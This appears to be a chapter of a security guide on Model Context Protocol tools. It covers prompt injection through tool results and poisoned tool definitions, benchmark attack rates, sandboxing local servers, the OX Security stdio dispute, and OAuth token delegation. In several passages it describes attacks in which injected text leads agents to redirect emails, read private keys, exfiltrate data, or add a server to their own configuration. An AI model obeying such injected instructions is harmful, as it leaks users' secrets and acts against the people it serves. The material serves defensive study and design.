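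A malicious tool's author can attack through the tool's definition, its results, or both. The definition may be harmless while the results contain the attack, perhaps only for certain users or after a month of harmless results. Precautions against hostile results are therefore necessary with an unfamiliar tool too, even if its definition has passed a review.

### Early measurements

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, became a common starting point for measuring prompt injection through tool results. It gives an agent 97 everyday tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and combines them with attacks to make 629 security tests. The applications are simulated, and the attacker's instructions are in the data the tools return. The simulation tracks the agent's actions, so one action can affect what the agent finds several steps later. InjecAgent, another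 2024 test, checked only a single step.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved the attack into the tool definitions. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each test, they put one poisoned definition into the system prompt alongside a server's legitimate ones, made an ordinary request and recorded the call the model wrote. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action.

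They tried three forms of the attack:

| What the poisoned definition does | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an argument in a call to another tool | The user emails a colleague, and the model substitutes the attacker's address | 46.7% |
| Offers a common function, then demands an extra step | The user asks for the time, and the model reads a private key | 36.7% |
| Poses as a background check | The user creates a file, and the model reads a private key first | 26.7% |

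Changing an argument probably works best because the model still calls the tool that the user wanted. Only one value is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. They succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, with DeepSeek-R1 close behind at 70.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the poisoned instructions in 34.3% of tests. It refused more often than any other model, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Most of the failed attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction without flagging it.

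The success rate leaves out some bad outcomes. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues scored these as failures because the attack was supposed to be stealthy, but the agent still ran a malicious tool.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Reasoning raised the attack success rate sharply, from 23.7% to 58.5% for Qwen3-32b. Size had a less consistent effect, since Qwen3-14b resisted better than the smaller Qwen3-8b. A low rate may also mean that a weak model failed to carry out a complicated instruction rather than resisted it.

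The wording of an attack has to suit where it appears, whether in a tool's result or its description. When InjecAgent's attacks were moved from results into descriptions, their success rate against Qwen3-8b fell to 0.1% with reasoning and zero without it. Attacks written as descriptions succeeded 41.8% and 14.0% of the time. A bare command can stand out in a result because the result is the newest text in the context. A description sits among many others, so an attack there needs to specify when its instruction applies and give a plausible reason for it. A model's good score on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that it will resist the other kind of attack.

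The attacks in MCPTox did not adapt to any defence. Language models wrote them from examples, and people checked that each was feasible. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497. The percentages are for the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced by their developers.

### Training the model and filtering its input

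Developers now train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system and developer instructions first, then the user's, then text from tools. If an email contradicts the user, the model should treat the email as something to report on. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 99.99% on its tests of the hierarchy, but those tests cover users who try to override higher-ranking instructions. A poisoned tool definition is harder to place in the hierarchy. In MCPTox, it was in the system prompt, which the model is trained to rely on.

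Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks and rewards it for finishing the legitimate task anyway. People can't write enough good attacks by hand, so OpenAI built a model to do it. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how this automated attacker learned through self-play, improving by competing against models that were also improving. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to injection through outside content rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The failure rate therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach for both the training and this test, so the results are better evidence of resistance to attacks of that style than to unfamiliar ones.

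Classifiers check text separately from the agent's model. Anthropic's classifiers, which it calls probes, inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Microsoft's Prompt Shields examines tool descriptions as well as responses. Microsoft also uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted input apart from the rest of the prompt, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

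How much a filter helps depends heavily on its quality. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Filters also share the model's problem of having to recognise a malicious instruction from its text. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a warning from Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the security company Gray Swan, that attackers have begun using long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

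Other defences work outside the model, checking or blocking the calls it writes. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the two approaches by adding a classifier that can stop dangerous calls.

### Injection rates in 2026

Two system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, give detailed results. Anthropic released its card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and OpenAI released its card for GPT-6 Astra in September. Both report tests using attacks that Gray Swan collected by having people compete to hijack leading models. The attacks try to make agents steal data, destroy it, compromise a system or move money. Anthropic's card also includes tests in which the attacker learns from earlier attempts. The Opus 5 figures below are for the model with extended thinking.

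| Test | Did the attacker adapt? | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | No, fixed set | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | No, fixed set | GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | No, fixed set | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | No, fixed set | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
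| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Yes, but on earlier models | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Same coding test | Yes, but on earlier models | Claude Opus 5 with probes | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Yes, on the test scenarios | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario |
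| Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Anthropic classes it as adaptive; professional testers supplied the attacks | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
| Same browser test | As above | Claude Opus 5 with auto mode | None |

One company's models have improved a lot. In the same coding test, the attacker succeeded against the previous Opus model, Claude Opus 4.8, in 7.03% of attempts and in 23 of the 40 scenarios. In the browser test, the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.8 without safeguards was 31.5%.

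Comparisons between companies are much less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in one Gray Swan set and 27.0% in the other, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly. Only some entries include the provider's safeguards. Even the order of models can change between tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, hidden instructions worked slightly more often against Sol (3.77%) than against its sister model Luna (2.94%). In the Gray Swan set that Anthropic used, Luna was far more vulnerable than Sol, at 43.9% within 15 attempts.

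Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that covers newer models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rate, 2.3% within 15 attacks, and iAfrica reports that Anthropic's models were close behind. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The same tool can therefore be far more dangerous with one model than with another. Gray Swan says it funds these public evaluations itself, which makes them more independent than a system card, though it also supplies testing tools that developers use.

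### Repeated and adaptive attempts

A low average success rate can be misleading because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Under that assumption, at Opus 5's coding rate of 0.56%, 200 attempts would produce at least one success in a scenario about 67% of the time, or in roughly 27 of 40 scenarios.

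The attacker actually broke 13. Attempts are not independent, because some scenarios resist every attack and others fail repeatedly. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. The average is a poor guide to the risk for a user whose task resembles that scenario.

Repeated attempts made prompt injection much more likely to succeed against earlier models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt through a graphical interface and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment,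 none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model, so results from one setting may not carry over to another.

Anthropic warns that a model can do well on a fixed set of known attacks and still fall to new ones, so it also tests with adaptive attackers. Its coding attacker was only partly adaptive, though. Gray Swan's software learned on earlier models and then tried the resulting attacks on Opus 5, so an attacker who trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. The perfect browser score doesn't rule out failures either. Zero failures in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. They are not a random sample, and attackers will look for attacks the testers missed.

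Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life in some respects, because the attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target's agent is set up and risks detection with each attempt. This is a fair point about attackers who send malicious emails to strangers, but a weaker one about the author of a malicious tool. That author may see the arguments of every call, can tell from them whether an injected instruction worked, and can change the tool's results between calls. Any attacker can also rehearse against a commercial model before approaching a victim.

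Besides repeating an attack on one agent, an attacker can place it on a web page that many agents read. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack worked 0.2% of the time, Opus 5's single-attempt rate in the Gray Swan test, about 20 would follow the malicious instruction. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

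The 2026 figures also mostly cover attacks in the content a tool returns, rather than in the tool's definition. Anthropic's card defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, and OpenAI's tests place it in third-party content. Neither card's prompt injection results include a separate rate for poisoned definitions, although MCPTox found that attacks need to be written differently for the two channels. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* cites a January 2026 paper in which automated tool poisoning succeeded up to 84.2% of the time across 12 agents. That figure is the attacker's best case, quoted by a security vendor, and cannot establish how often a current model would follow a poisoned definition.

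## What a tool can reach on the user's machine

Prompt injection works only if the model acts on the attacker's text. But a local tool is also a program on the user's computer, and its code runs even if the model doesn't act on that text.

### How a host launches a local server

Suppose Ana keeps the studio's invoices on her laptop and wants the assistant to read them. She installs a local MCP server, and the host's configuration file gains an entry like this:

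```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "invoice-reader": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["invoice_reader.py", "/home/ana/invoices"],
      "env": { "ACCOUNTS_KEY": "..." }
    }
  }
}
```

When the host starts, it has the operating system run `python` with those two arguments as a new process, which is a running copy of a program. The host writes requests to the process's standard input and reads replies from its standard output, two text channels that a process normally has. The MCP name for this arrangement is stdio.

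The official Python software development kit for building hosts does this in a few lines of code, shown on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *stdio* reference page. It takes a command, its arguments, any extra environment variables and a working directory, and starts the process. It doesn't first check that the command belongs to an MCP server. The only sure test would be to start the program and see whether it replies correctly.

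The process normally runs as Ana, so it has the same ambient authority as any program she starts herself. The Model Context Protocol's security policy accepts this, stating that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the SDK's stdio connection is not a sandbox.

### What the process inherits

| Resource | What the server can normally reach | Common exceptions |
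|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything Ana can open, change or delete | Files that need an administrator, and folders that macOS guards with its own prompt |
| Environment variables | A short default list, plus any that the configuration adds | Some hosts pass more |
| Stored keys | SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser sessions in Ana's files | Keys with a passphrase, or in a keychain that asks before releasing them |
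| Network | Internet addresses and other machines in the studio | Whatever a firewall blocks |
| Local services | Databases and other programs that accept connections on the laptop | Services with their own password |
| Other programs | Any program Ana could start, with the same access | Programs that need an administrator |

For a developer's machine, the security company Cantina adds source code, package-manager logins and internal company services to the list. The damage therefore depends more on what Ana keeps on her laptop than on which tool she installed.

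Environment variables are named pieces of text that a program receives when it starts, and developers often keep keys in them. By default, the official SDKs pass only a few of them to the server. On Mac and Linux, the TypeScript version passes `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER`, according to the list reproduced in Glama's *Codebase MCP*. A cloud key that Ana set in her terminal therefore doesn't reach the server automatically. This protection is limited, because `HOME` gives the location of her personal files, and the script that sets the cloud key is often one of them.

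Other programs on the laptop can also call some local servers, because those servers accept connections over the laptop's internal network address instead of stdio. Sometimes a website can call them too. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns of DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's web address first leads to the attacker's site and then to the user's machine, so the browser treats the local server as part of the site. The guidance recommends stdio for local servers because only the host that launched a server can then reach it.

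### Why a narrow purpose doesn't narrow the access

The host passes the folder path in the configuration above, `/home/ana/invoices`, to the server as text, which doesn't by itself restrict what the server can open. An honest server checks each requested file against that folder, but a malicious one can ignore the folder and open Ana's SSH key. The operating system will allow this because Ana has permission to open that file.

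The tool's description and schema don't limit what its code can do either, because the code can act on data that never appeared in a call. A tool that takes no arguments and returns the time runs with the same access as one that manages Ana's whole hard drive.

When a tool's code does what it is supposed to do but something else goes wrong, a narrow tool still has an advantage over a general shell tool, which runs any text command it is given.

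| What goes wrong | Honest file reader, checking one folder | Shell tool |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile email misleads the model | The model can read the wrong invoice | The model can delete files, install programs or send data out |
| The model misunderstands the task | It returns the wrong invoice | It may run a destructive command |
| The user has to approve a call | The request shows a file name | The request may show a script's name without its contents |
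| The author adds malicious code | The code can do anything Ana's account can | The code can do anything Ana's account can |

A narrow tool limits what the model can do, but not what the tool's author can do. A developer who replaces a shell tool with five small tools is therefore much better protected against prompt injection, but no better protected against a dishonest tool author.

Developers often try to limit a shell tool by listing the programs it may run. This works badly if the list includes programs that can run other programs, as most language interpreters and package managers can. If the list includes `python`, for example, the tool can do anything that someone can write in Python.

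### Installation, start-up and call

A server's code can run at three points, and asking the user before each call comes too late for two of them.

| When code runs | Example | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | A package runs a setup script while it installs | Disabling such scripts, or reading them first |
| Start-up | The host launches the server, which reads files before it has listed any tools | Refusing the launch command |
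| Call | The server runs its `read_invoice` function | Refusing the call |

Installation scripts are an ordinary feature of npm, the main package manager for JavaScript. A worm called Shai-Hulud used them in late 2025 to steal credentials and spread through more than 795 packages (Hirschberg, 2026, *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*). A malicious script may execute while the host is not running.

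The approval that matters at start-up covers the whole server. The Model Context Protocol requires any host with one-click installation to show the exact, complete command, label it as potentially dangerous and wait for the user to agree. This can expose a suspicious command, but it reveals little about the invoice reader, whose command shows only that Python will run a file called `invoice_reader.py`.

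Some commands, such as npm's `npx`, can download a package and run it in one step, and many MCP servers start this way. If the command specifies the latest version, Ana may approve it once and run different code a month later under the same approval. Cantina advises companies to pin the package to a specific version.

Refusing a call keeps its arguments from the server, which may matter a lot if they contain private data. But the server process is already running, so a malicious server could copy Ana's files while she is still reading the approval dialog, and the chat wouldn't show it. Start-up code can do this without the model, unlike the line jumping that Trail of Bits demonstrated.

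### The dispute over MCP's local transport

In April 2026 the security company OX Security announced a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in MCP. The company's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* traces the vulnerability to the function that launches local servers. The official SDKs run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but the command has already run.

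This is harmless if the developer wrote the command. It becomes a serious flaw if an outsider can supply it, and the company's researchers found many products where that was possible. OX Security describes four of them in detail:

| Product | Who could supply the command | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letta, a platform for building agents | A logged-in user | The web page offered only remote servers, but the backend also accepted local ones |
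| LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM | Anyone who could reach the installation | It issued a session token without requiring a login |
| Flowise, another tool for building agents | Someone able to add a server | It allowed only certain programs, but one of them could run other commands |
| Windsurf, a coding application | The author of a malicious web page | Injected text led the agent to add a server to its own configuration file |

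The permitted program in Flowise was `npx`, which has an option to run any command. At Letta, the researchers altered a request from the web page and ran commands on the company's production servers. They also found 915 LangFlow installations reachable from the internet. In all, they ran commands on six live platforms.

The announcement lists ten affected products with entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, including LiteLLM, GPT Researcher and DocsGPT. It marked three as patched at publication. It also describes Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but says Windsurf was the only coding application where the attack needed no user interaction. However, the published attack on Windsurf begins when the user visits the malicious page and copies a prompt from it. The user has no chance to see or approve the change to the configuration.

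Anthropic declined to change the design. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, it replied in January 2026 that launching a process is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and "does represent a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes another Anthropic statement, which rejects the vulnerability claim because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two toolkits that build on the same function, also considered the behaviour intended. ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to urge caution with stdio adapters and to make developers responsible for securing their code.

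The permission argument applies to only part of the disclosure. Judging by its wording, it concerns an agent that edits a configuration file on the user's own machine, where the host can show the user the edit and ask for approval. Cursor does require that approval. But when a stranger sends a command to a company's LangFlow server over the internet, nobody at the company sees a permission dialog. According to OX Security, Windsurf had no permission step at all.

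The working attacks on named products are much stronger evidence than OX Security's headline figures of more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Downloading the SDK doesn't create an opening by itself, because an application may use a fixed launch command that outsiders can't change. A server can also be reachable from the internet without letting strangers choose that command.

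Hirschberg, the chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, accepts that the products had real bugs but rejects the claim that MCP is unusual. Many developer tools read a command from a file and run it. Jupyter, a popular program for data analysis, has used nearly the same format for about a decade. Hirschberg compares the checks that different tools make before running such a command:

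| Source of the command | Check before it runs |
|---|---|
| direnv, which sets up a project's environment | Approval of the exact file contents, renewed after any edit |
| VS Code tasks | Approval of the folder, once |
| MCP servers in Claude Desktop and Cursor | Approval of each server, plus a restart |
| npm installation scripts | None unless the user turns scripts off |
| The `initializeCommand` setting for development containers | None |

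MCP ranks in the middle of the comparison. Running a command from a configuration file is normal, but weak checks in other tools don't make MCP's check strong. More importantly, Hirschberg points out that all these designs depend on a person looking at the file before a tool runs it. An agent can now write the file itself after reading a malicious web page, so depending on that is no longer safe for any tool in the table.

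OX Security proposed that the SDKs allow only approved commands, or at least require developers to set a flag with a name like `allow_unsafe_command_execution`. It claims that one such change would instantly protect every product built on the SDKs, which is too optimistic. Many legitimate servers start through `python` or `npx`, so a general list would have to include them and would have the same weakness as Flowise's. A flag would be easy to add and might make a developer stop and think, but a careless developer would copy it from an example.

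Anthropic is right that launching programs isn't a flaw in a function designed to do so. But OX Security has shown that many developers used it without realising it would run any command, which is a good reason for the SDK to warn them. The most reliable fix is for applications to let the user pick a server from a menu, then look up the command for that server. Applications should also stop an agent from editing its own list of servers. Cantina recounts that after a similar flaw in Cursor, its developers blocked the agent from writing to the files that hold this list without approval.

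### How a remote server ran code locally

A remote server's code runs on someone else's computer, so it normally receives only the arguments and credentials sent to it. In 2025, a flaw in mcp-remote removed this separation between the server and the user's machine. mcp-remote is a small, widely used program that runs on the user's machine and lets a host built for local servers connect to a remote one.

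When a remote server requires the user to log in, it sends the connector a web address to open in the user's browser. Vulnerable versions of mcp-remote passed this address to the operating system in a way that allowed part of it to run as a command. A malicious server could therefore run a command on the user's machine by including it in the address.

The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-6514. 8kSec, a security training company, credits the security company JFrog with disclosing it. 8kSec also reproduces the official entry, which describes the flaw as command injection "when connecting to untrusted MCP servers". The attack happened during connection, so the model didn't have to call a tool or read any hostile text. MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected.

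Unlike OX Security's cases, this was a plain coding error, and updating the connector fixes it. The Model Context Protocol's guidance now requires hosts to accept only ordinary web addresses for logging in and forbids them to open an address through a command shell. "Remote" describes where the server's code is supposed to run, but Ana also relies on every local program that processes the server's replies, and any of them may have a similar bug.

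### How a sandbox enforces a limit

A sandbox enforces limits from outside the tool. To open a file or a network connection, a process must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. With a sandbox, the kernel checks the request against a separate policy as well as Ana's own permissions. The policy also covers any programs that the process starts. The invoice reader can then open only the invoices folder, even if its author wrote code to open everything.

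Operating systems have several mechanisms for limiting what a tool can reach. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends AppContainers on Windows and seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux. Seccomp restricts the kinds of request a process may make to the kernel, while AppArmor and SELinux restrict which files and other resources it may use. The agency also recommends sending outgoing connections through a proxy that permits only named addresses.

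A container gives a process its own view of the file system and network. Ana could start the invoice reader in one with this command:

```
docker run --rm -i --network none \
  -v /home/ana/invoices:/data:ro invoice-reader
```

The `-v` option makes one folder visible inside the container, and `ro` makes it read-only. `--network none` removes outside network access, and `-i` keeps standard input open so the host can still send requests. Ana's SSH key isn't in the container's file system, so the server can't open it by guessing its name. Her configuration limits the server here because the container software enforces it. *MCP Security*, from Docker, which sells container software, lists running MCP servers directly on the host with broad privileges as a risk.

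Containers on Linux share the machine's kernel, so a kernel bug may let a process escape. Users also weaken containers by sharing too much with them. A container with access to Ana's whole home folder protects very little of what she cares about, and a process in a container with access to Docker's control channel can usually take over the machine.

A virtual machine isolates a tool more strongly than a container does because it runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. An attacker who breaks that kernel still has to break the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. A virtual machine uses more memory and takes more effort to set up, and shared folders and copied credentials are as exposed as in a container. Virtual machines make most sense for code that nobody has examined, particularly if it needs to install other software.

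### Defaults in two coding agents

Coding agents constantly run shell commands, so their developers have built in sandboxes. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex started with different defaults. The table shows how they compared in late 2025, and later versions may differ.

| | Claude Code, late 2025 | Codex, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user enabled it | On |
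| Files | With the sandbox on, commands could write in the project folder and read most other files | In a version-controlled project, commands could write in the project folder and read most other files |
| Network | Through a proxy, with a prompt for new sites | Off until the user enabled it |
| Programs that a command started | Same limits as the command | Same limits as the command |

Codex had the safer defaults, particularly for the network. Both sandboxes let commands read many of the user's files, so much of the protection for Ana's private files came from blocking network access. If a user turned on unrestricted network access to install a package, a command could also send her SSH key off the machine.

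MCP servers need a separate check. Programs inherit a sandbox from whatever starts them, and the host usually starts an MCP server itself rather than through its sandboxed shell tool. Claude Code's sandbox covered shell commands and the programs they started, but not servers that the host launched directly. A diagram in *The MCP STDIO Remote Code Execution Flaw* (Vaughan, 2026) shows Codex reading an MCP server's launch command from its configuration and asking the operating system to run it, with no sandbox in between.

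A user who sees that the sandbox is on could therefore still be running an unfamiliar server with full access to her account. She can test this by writing a small server that tries to create a harmless file outside the project folder. If the file appears, the sandbox doesn't cover servers, and she needs to run them in a container or a separate sandbox.

### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox doesn't prevent a tool from misusing the access it permits. If the invoice reader may also write to its folder, it can delete the invoices or change the bank details on them. Backups help recover deleted invoices, but a changed account number may go unnoticed until a client has paid the wrong person.

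An agent confined to a software project's folder can also cause harm outside it later. The folder often contains files that other programs will run, such as installation scripts, editor tasks and Git's automatic hooks. A sandboxed agent can write a command into one of these files, and the developer may then run it in an ordinary terminal outside the sandbox. Hirschberg therefore recommends denying agents write access to Git's hooks. Developers should also review changes to such files before running anything in the project.

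Network rules have a similar gap. A proxy may allow connections to GitHub so the agent can download code, but an attacker with a GitHub account could then receive stolen data through the approved site. Rules that also restrict which account or type of request the tool may use are stronger, but take more work to maintain.

Even a server with no network access can leak data through the model's other tools. The invoice reader in Ana's container returns its results to the host, which gives them to the model. If the model has an email tool, a malicious instruction in those results could cause it to send the invoices out. The container doesn't prevent this even when it works correctly, because the server's job is to return text.

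Finally, Ana's configuration gives the server an `ACCOUNTS_KEY`, which it needs to look up payments. A sandbox can't hide a secret that the user has passed in. If the server can reach the internet, it can send the key to its author, who can use it from another computer. Ana can reduce the damage by issuing a key that only allows reading payment records. A safer design keeps the key outside the sandbox, in a proxy that adds it to permitted requests. A malicious server could still misuse the accounts service while it runs, but it couldn't copy the key for later use.

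## The credentials and data a remote tool receives

Ana could connect the assistant to a remote server instead of running the invoice reader on her laptop. Code on someone else's computer normally can't open her SSH key. But the server's operator receives every argument the model writes for its tools, and a server that works with Ana's accounts also needs access to those accounts.

Suppose the studio keeps its books with an online accounting service, and a fictional company called Tallyline runs an MCP server that looks up payments there. If Ana gave Tallyline her accounting password, Tallyline could do everything she can do in the account until she changed the password. OAuth, an open standard for connecting accounts, lets her grant limited access without sharing her password.

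### How the host gets a token

In OAuth, an authorization server logs the user in, asks for consent and issues access tokens. Tallyline may run its own or use another company's. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps, which for Ana go like this:

1. The host sends Tallyline a request without a token. Tallyline refuses it with an HTTP 401 error, which gives the address of a metadata file and may name the scopes the host needs.
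2. The host reads the file to find Tallyline's authorization server, then fetches that server's own metadata to learn where to send Ana.
3. The host identifies itself with a client ID. The preferred kind is a web address, where the authorization server finds the host's name and the return addresses it uses.
4. The host opens Ana's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the scopes it wants and, in a field called `resource`, the server where it intends to use the token.
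5. Ana logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends her browser back to the host with a one-time code.
6. The host exchanges the code for an access token. It may also get a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens later without asking Ana.
7. The host sends the access token in a header with every request. Tallyline checks that the token is valid, has the right scope and has Tallyline as its audience, meaning the service for which the authorization server issued it.

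The code travels through Ana's browser, where an attacker may be able to intercept it. A technique called PKCE makes a stolen code useless. Before opening the browser, the host generates a random secret and sends the authorization server only a hash of it. To redeem the code, the host must present the secret itself, which the attacker doesn't have.

A host also deals with many authorization servers, and a malicious one might trick the host into sending it an authorization code issued by a legitimate one. Since July 2026, the host has had to record which authorization server it chose and compare that with the issuer named in the response. Authorization servers don't yet have to include the issuer, so this check doesn't always happen.

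Discovery is risky even before Ana logs in to anything, because a malicious server chooses the addresses that the host fetches. If the host runs in a company's data centre, one of those addresses could point to an internal database or to the service that issues cloud credentials. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that hosts running on servers block private network addresses during discovery.

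### How scopes grow

Tallyline's refusal might include the scope `payments:read`, in which case the host should request only that scope. If the refusal includes no scopes, the host requests every scope in Tallyline's metadata file. Under the specification, that list is meant to be the minimum for basic use, but Tallyline writes it, and a careless developer may list everything. The main risk to Ana is that the model in her own assistant, if misled, could then use more of Tallyline's tools.

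If Ana later asks the assistant to record a payment, Tallyline returns a 403 error that lists the required scope, `payments:write`. The host should ask her to approve a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, so that it keeps the access it still needs. The drawback is that permissions accumulate, so a simple lookup in November may carry the write access that Ana granted for one task in March.

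### Who holds which token

The token from this flow, the Tallyline token, only gives the host access to Tallyline. To reach Ana's books, Tallyline runs a second OAuth flow, in which it is the client. Ana's browser goes to the accounting service, she approves Tallyline's access, and Tallyline receives an accounting token. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of double flow in 81 of the 119 servers they tested closely.

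| Party | What it holds | What it could do if dishonest or compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Model | No token, since the host adds it to the request | Write a harmful call for the host to send |
| Host | The Tallyline token and perhaps a refresh token | Make any call the scopes permit, without Ana asking |
| Tallyline's authorization server | The power to issue Tallyline tokens | Give a stranger a token in Ana's name |
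| Tallyline | The accounting token, plus the Tallyline token in each request | Use the accounting token at any time for anything its scopes permit |
| Accounting service | Ana's books | Read or falsify records it already stores |

The scope `payments:read` on the Tallyline token restricts only the host. If Tallyline asked the accounting service for full access, it could change the studio's bank details even though the assistant's settings showed a read-only tool. Ana would see the request for full access only on the accounting service's own consent page, so she has reason to read that page carefully.

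A remote tool can receive more access than its task needs. The NSA reports that users of the GitHub MCP server give it blanket access to act for them, which can include reading and writing all their repositories, public and private, not just the one they are working on.

### Three ways to reach the user's data

Instead of using Ana's delegated identity, Tallyline could log in to the accounting service with a service account that all its users share, or with a static API key, a long-lived string that works for whoever presents it.

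| | Shared service account | Ana's delegated identity | Static API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose permissions apply | The service account's, whoever is asking | Ana's, reduced to the token's scopes | The key's, which may cover the whole account |
| What the accounting service's log shows | The service account | Ana, acting through Tallyline | The key, and perhaps the person who created it |
| How to revoke access | Disable the account, which cuts off everyone, or have Tallyline block one user | Ana disconnects Tallyline, though an access token may work until it expires | Delete the key, which cuts off every program that has a copy |

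A shared service account works well for information that every user may see, such as a price list. With private records, the server has to determine what each user may see, and the upstream service can't catch its mistakes. If an intern at the studio asks for the salary records, the accounting service receives a valid request from an account with permission to read them. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that MCP servers commonly reuse authorization saved from an earlier call without checking who is calling now.

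Static keys are common partly because many of the services people want to connect don't support OAuth, as Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out. The host's operator may hold such keys too. According to Okta's *Threat Research*, customers who connect another company's security product to Microsoft Security Copilot give Microsoft a password, an API key or OAuth client credentials, which Microsoft stores on its servers.

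A key that can only read payments exposes less than an OAuth token with full access to the accounting records, so OAuth isn't automatically safer. The advantages of delegated access are that tokens can expire, users can cancel them one at a time, and the log shows a person's name.

However, the log would name Ana even if a malicious email had prompted the request. If Ana removes Tallyline from the assistant, the host may delete its Tallyline token, but Tallyline still has the accounting token. To revoke that access, she also has to disconnect Tallyline in the accounting service's settings.

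### Why a server may not pass a token on

MCP forbids Tallyline from skipping the second OAuth flow by forwarding a token that the host obtained for the accounting service. Forwarding would be easier to build, and Ana would see one consent page instead of two. However, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it and to use a separate token for each upstream service.

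Part of the reason is record-keeping. With a forwarded token, the accounting service's log could show Ana's assistant as the source of requests that Tallyline sent. Tallyline might also be unable to read the token, and then it couldn't tell which host was calling. Rate limits and monitoring that depend on knowing the caller would fail, and after a theft, investigators would start with the wrong system.

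Accepting tokens without checking their audience is more dangerous. Suppose Ana uses the same login provider for Tallyline and a weather app, and the app receives a token meant only for the weather service. If Tallyline accepts any valid token from that provider, the app's operator can send it Ana's weather token and read her payments. One dishonest or hacked service could use its users' tokens to get into every other service that skips this check.

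The ban does little to protect Ana from Tallyline itself, which holds an accounting token either way, but it does keep that access separate. The accounting service can identify Tallyline as the token's holder, Ana can cancel that token without disconnecting anything else, and a thief who steals the Tallyline token can't use it at the accounting service.

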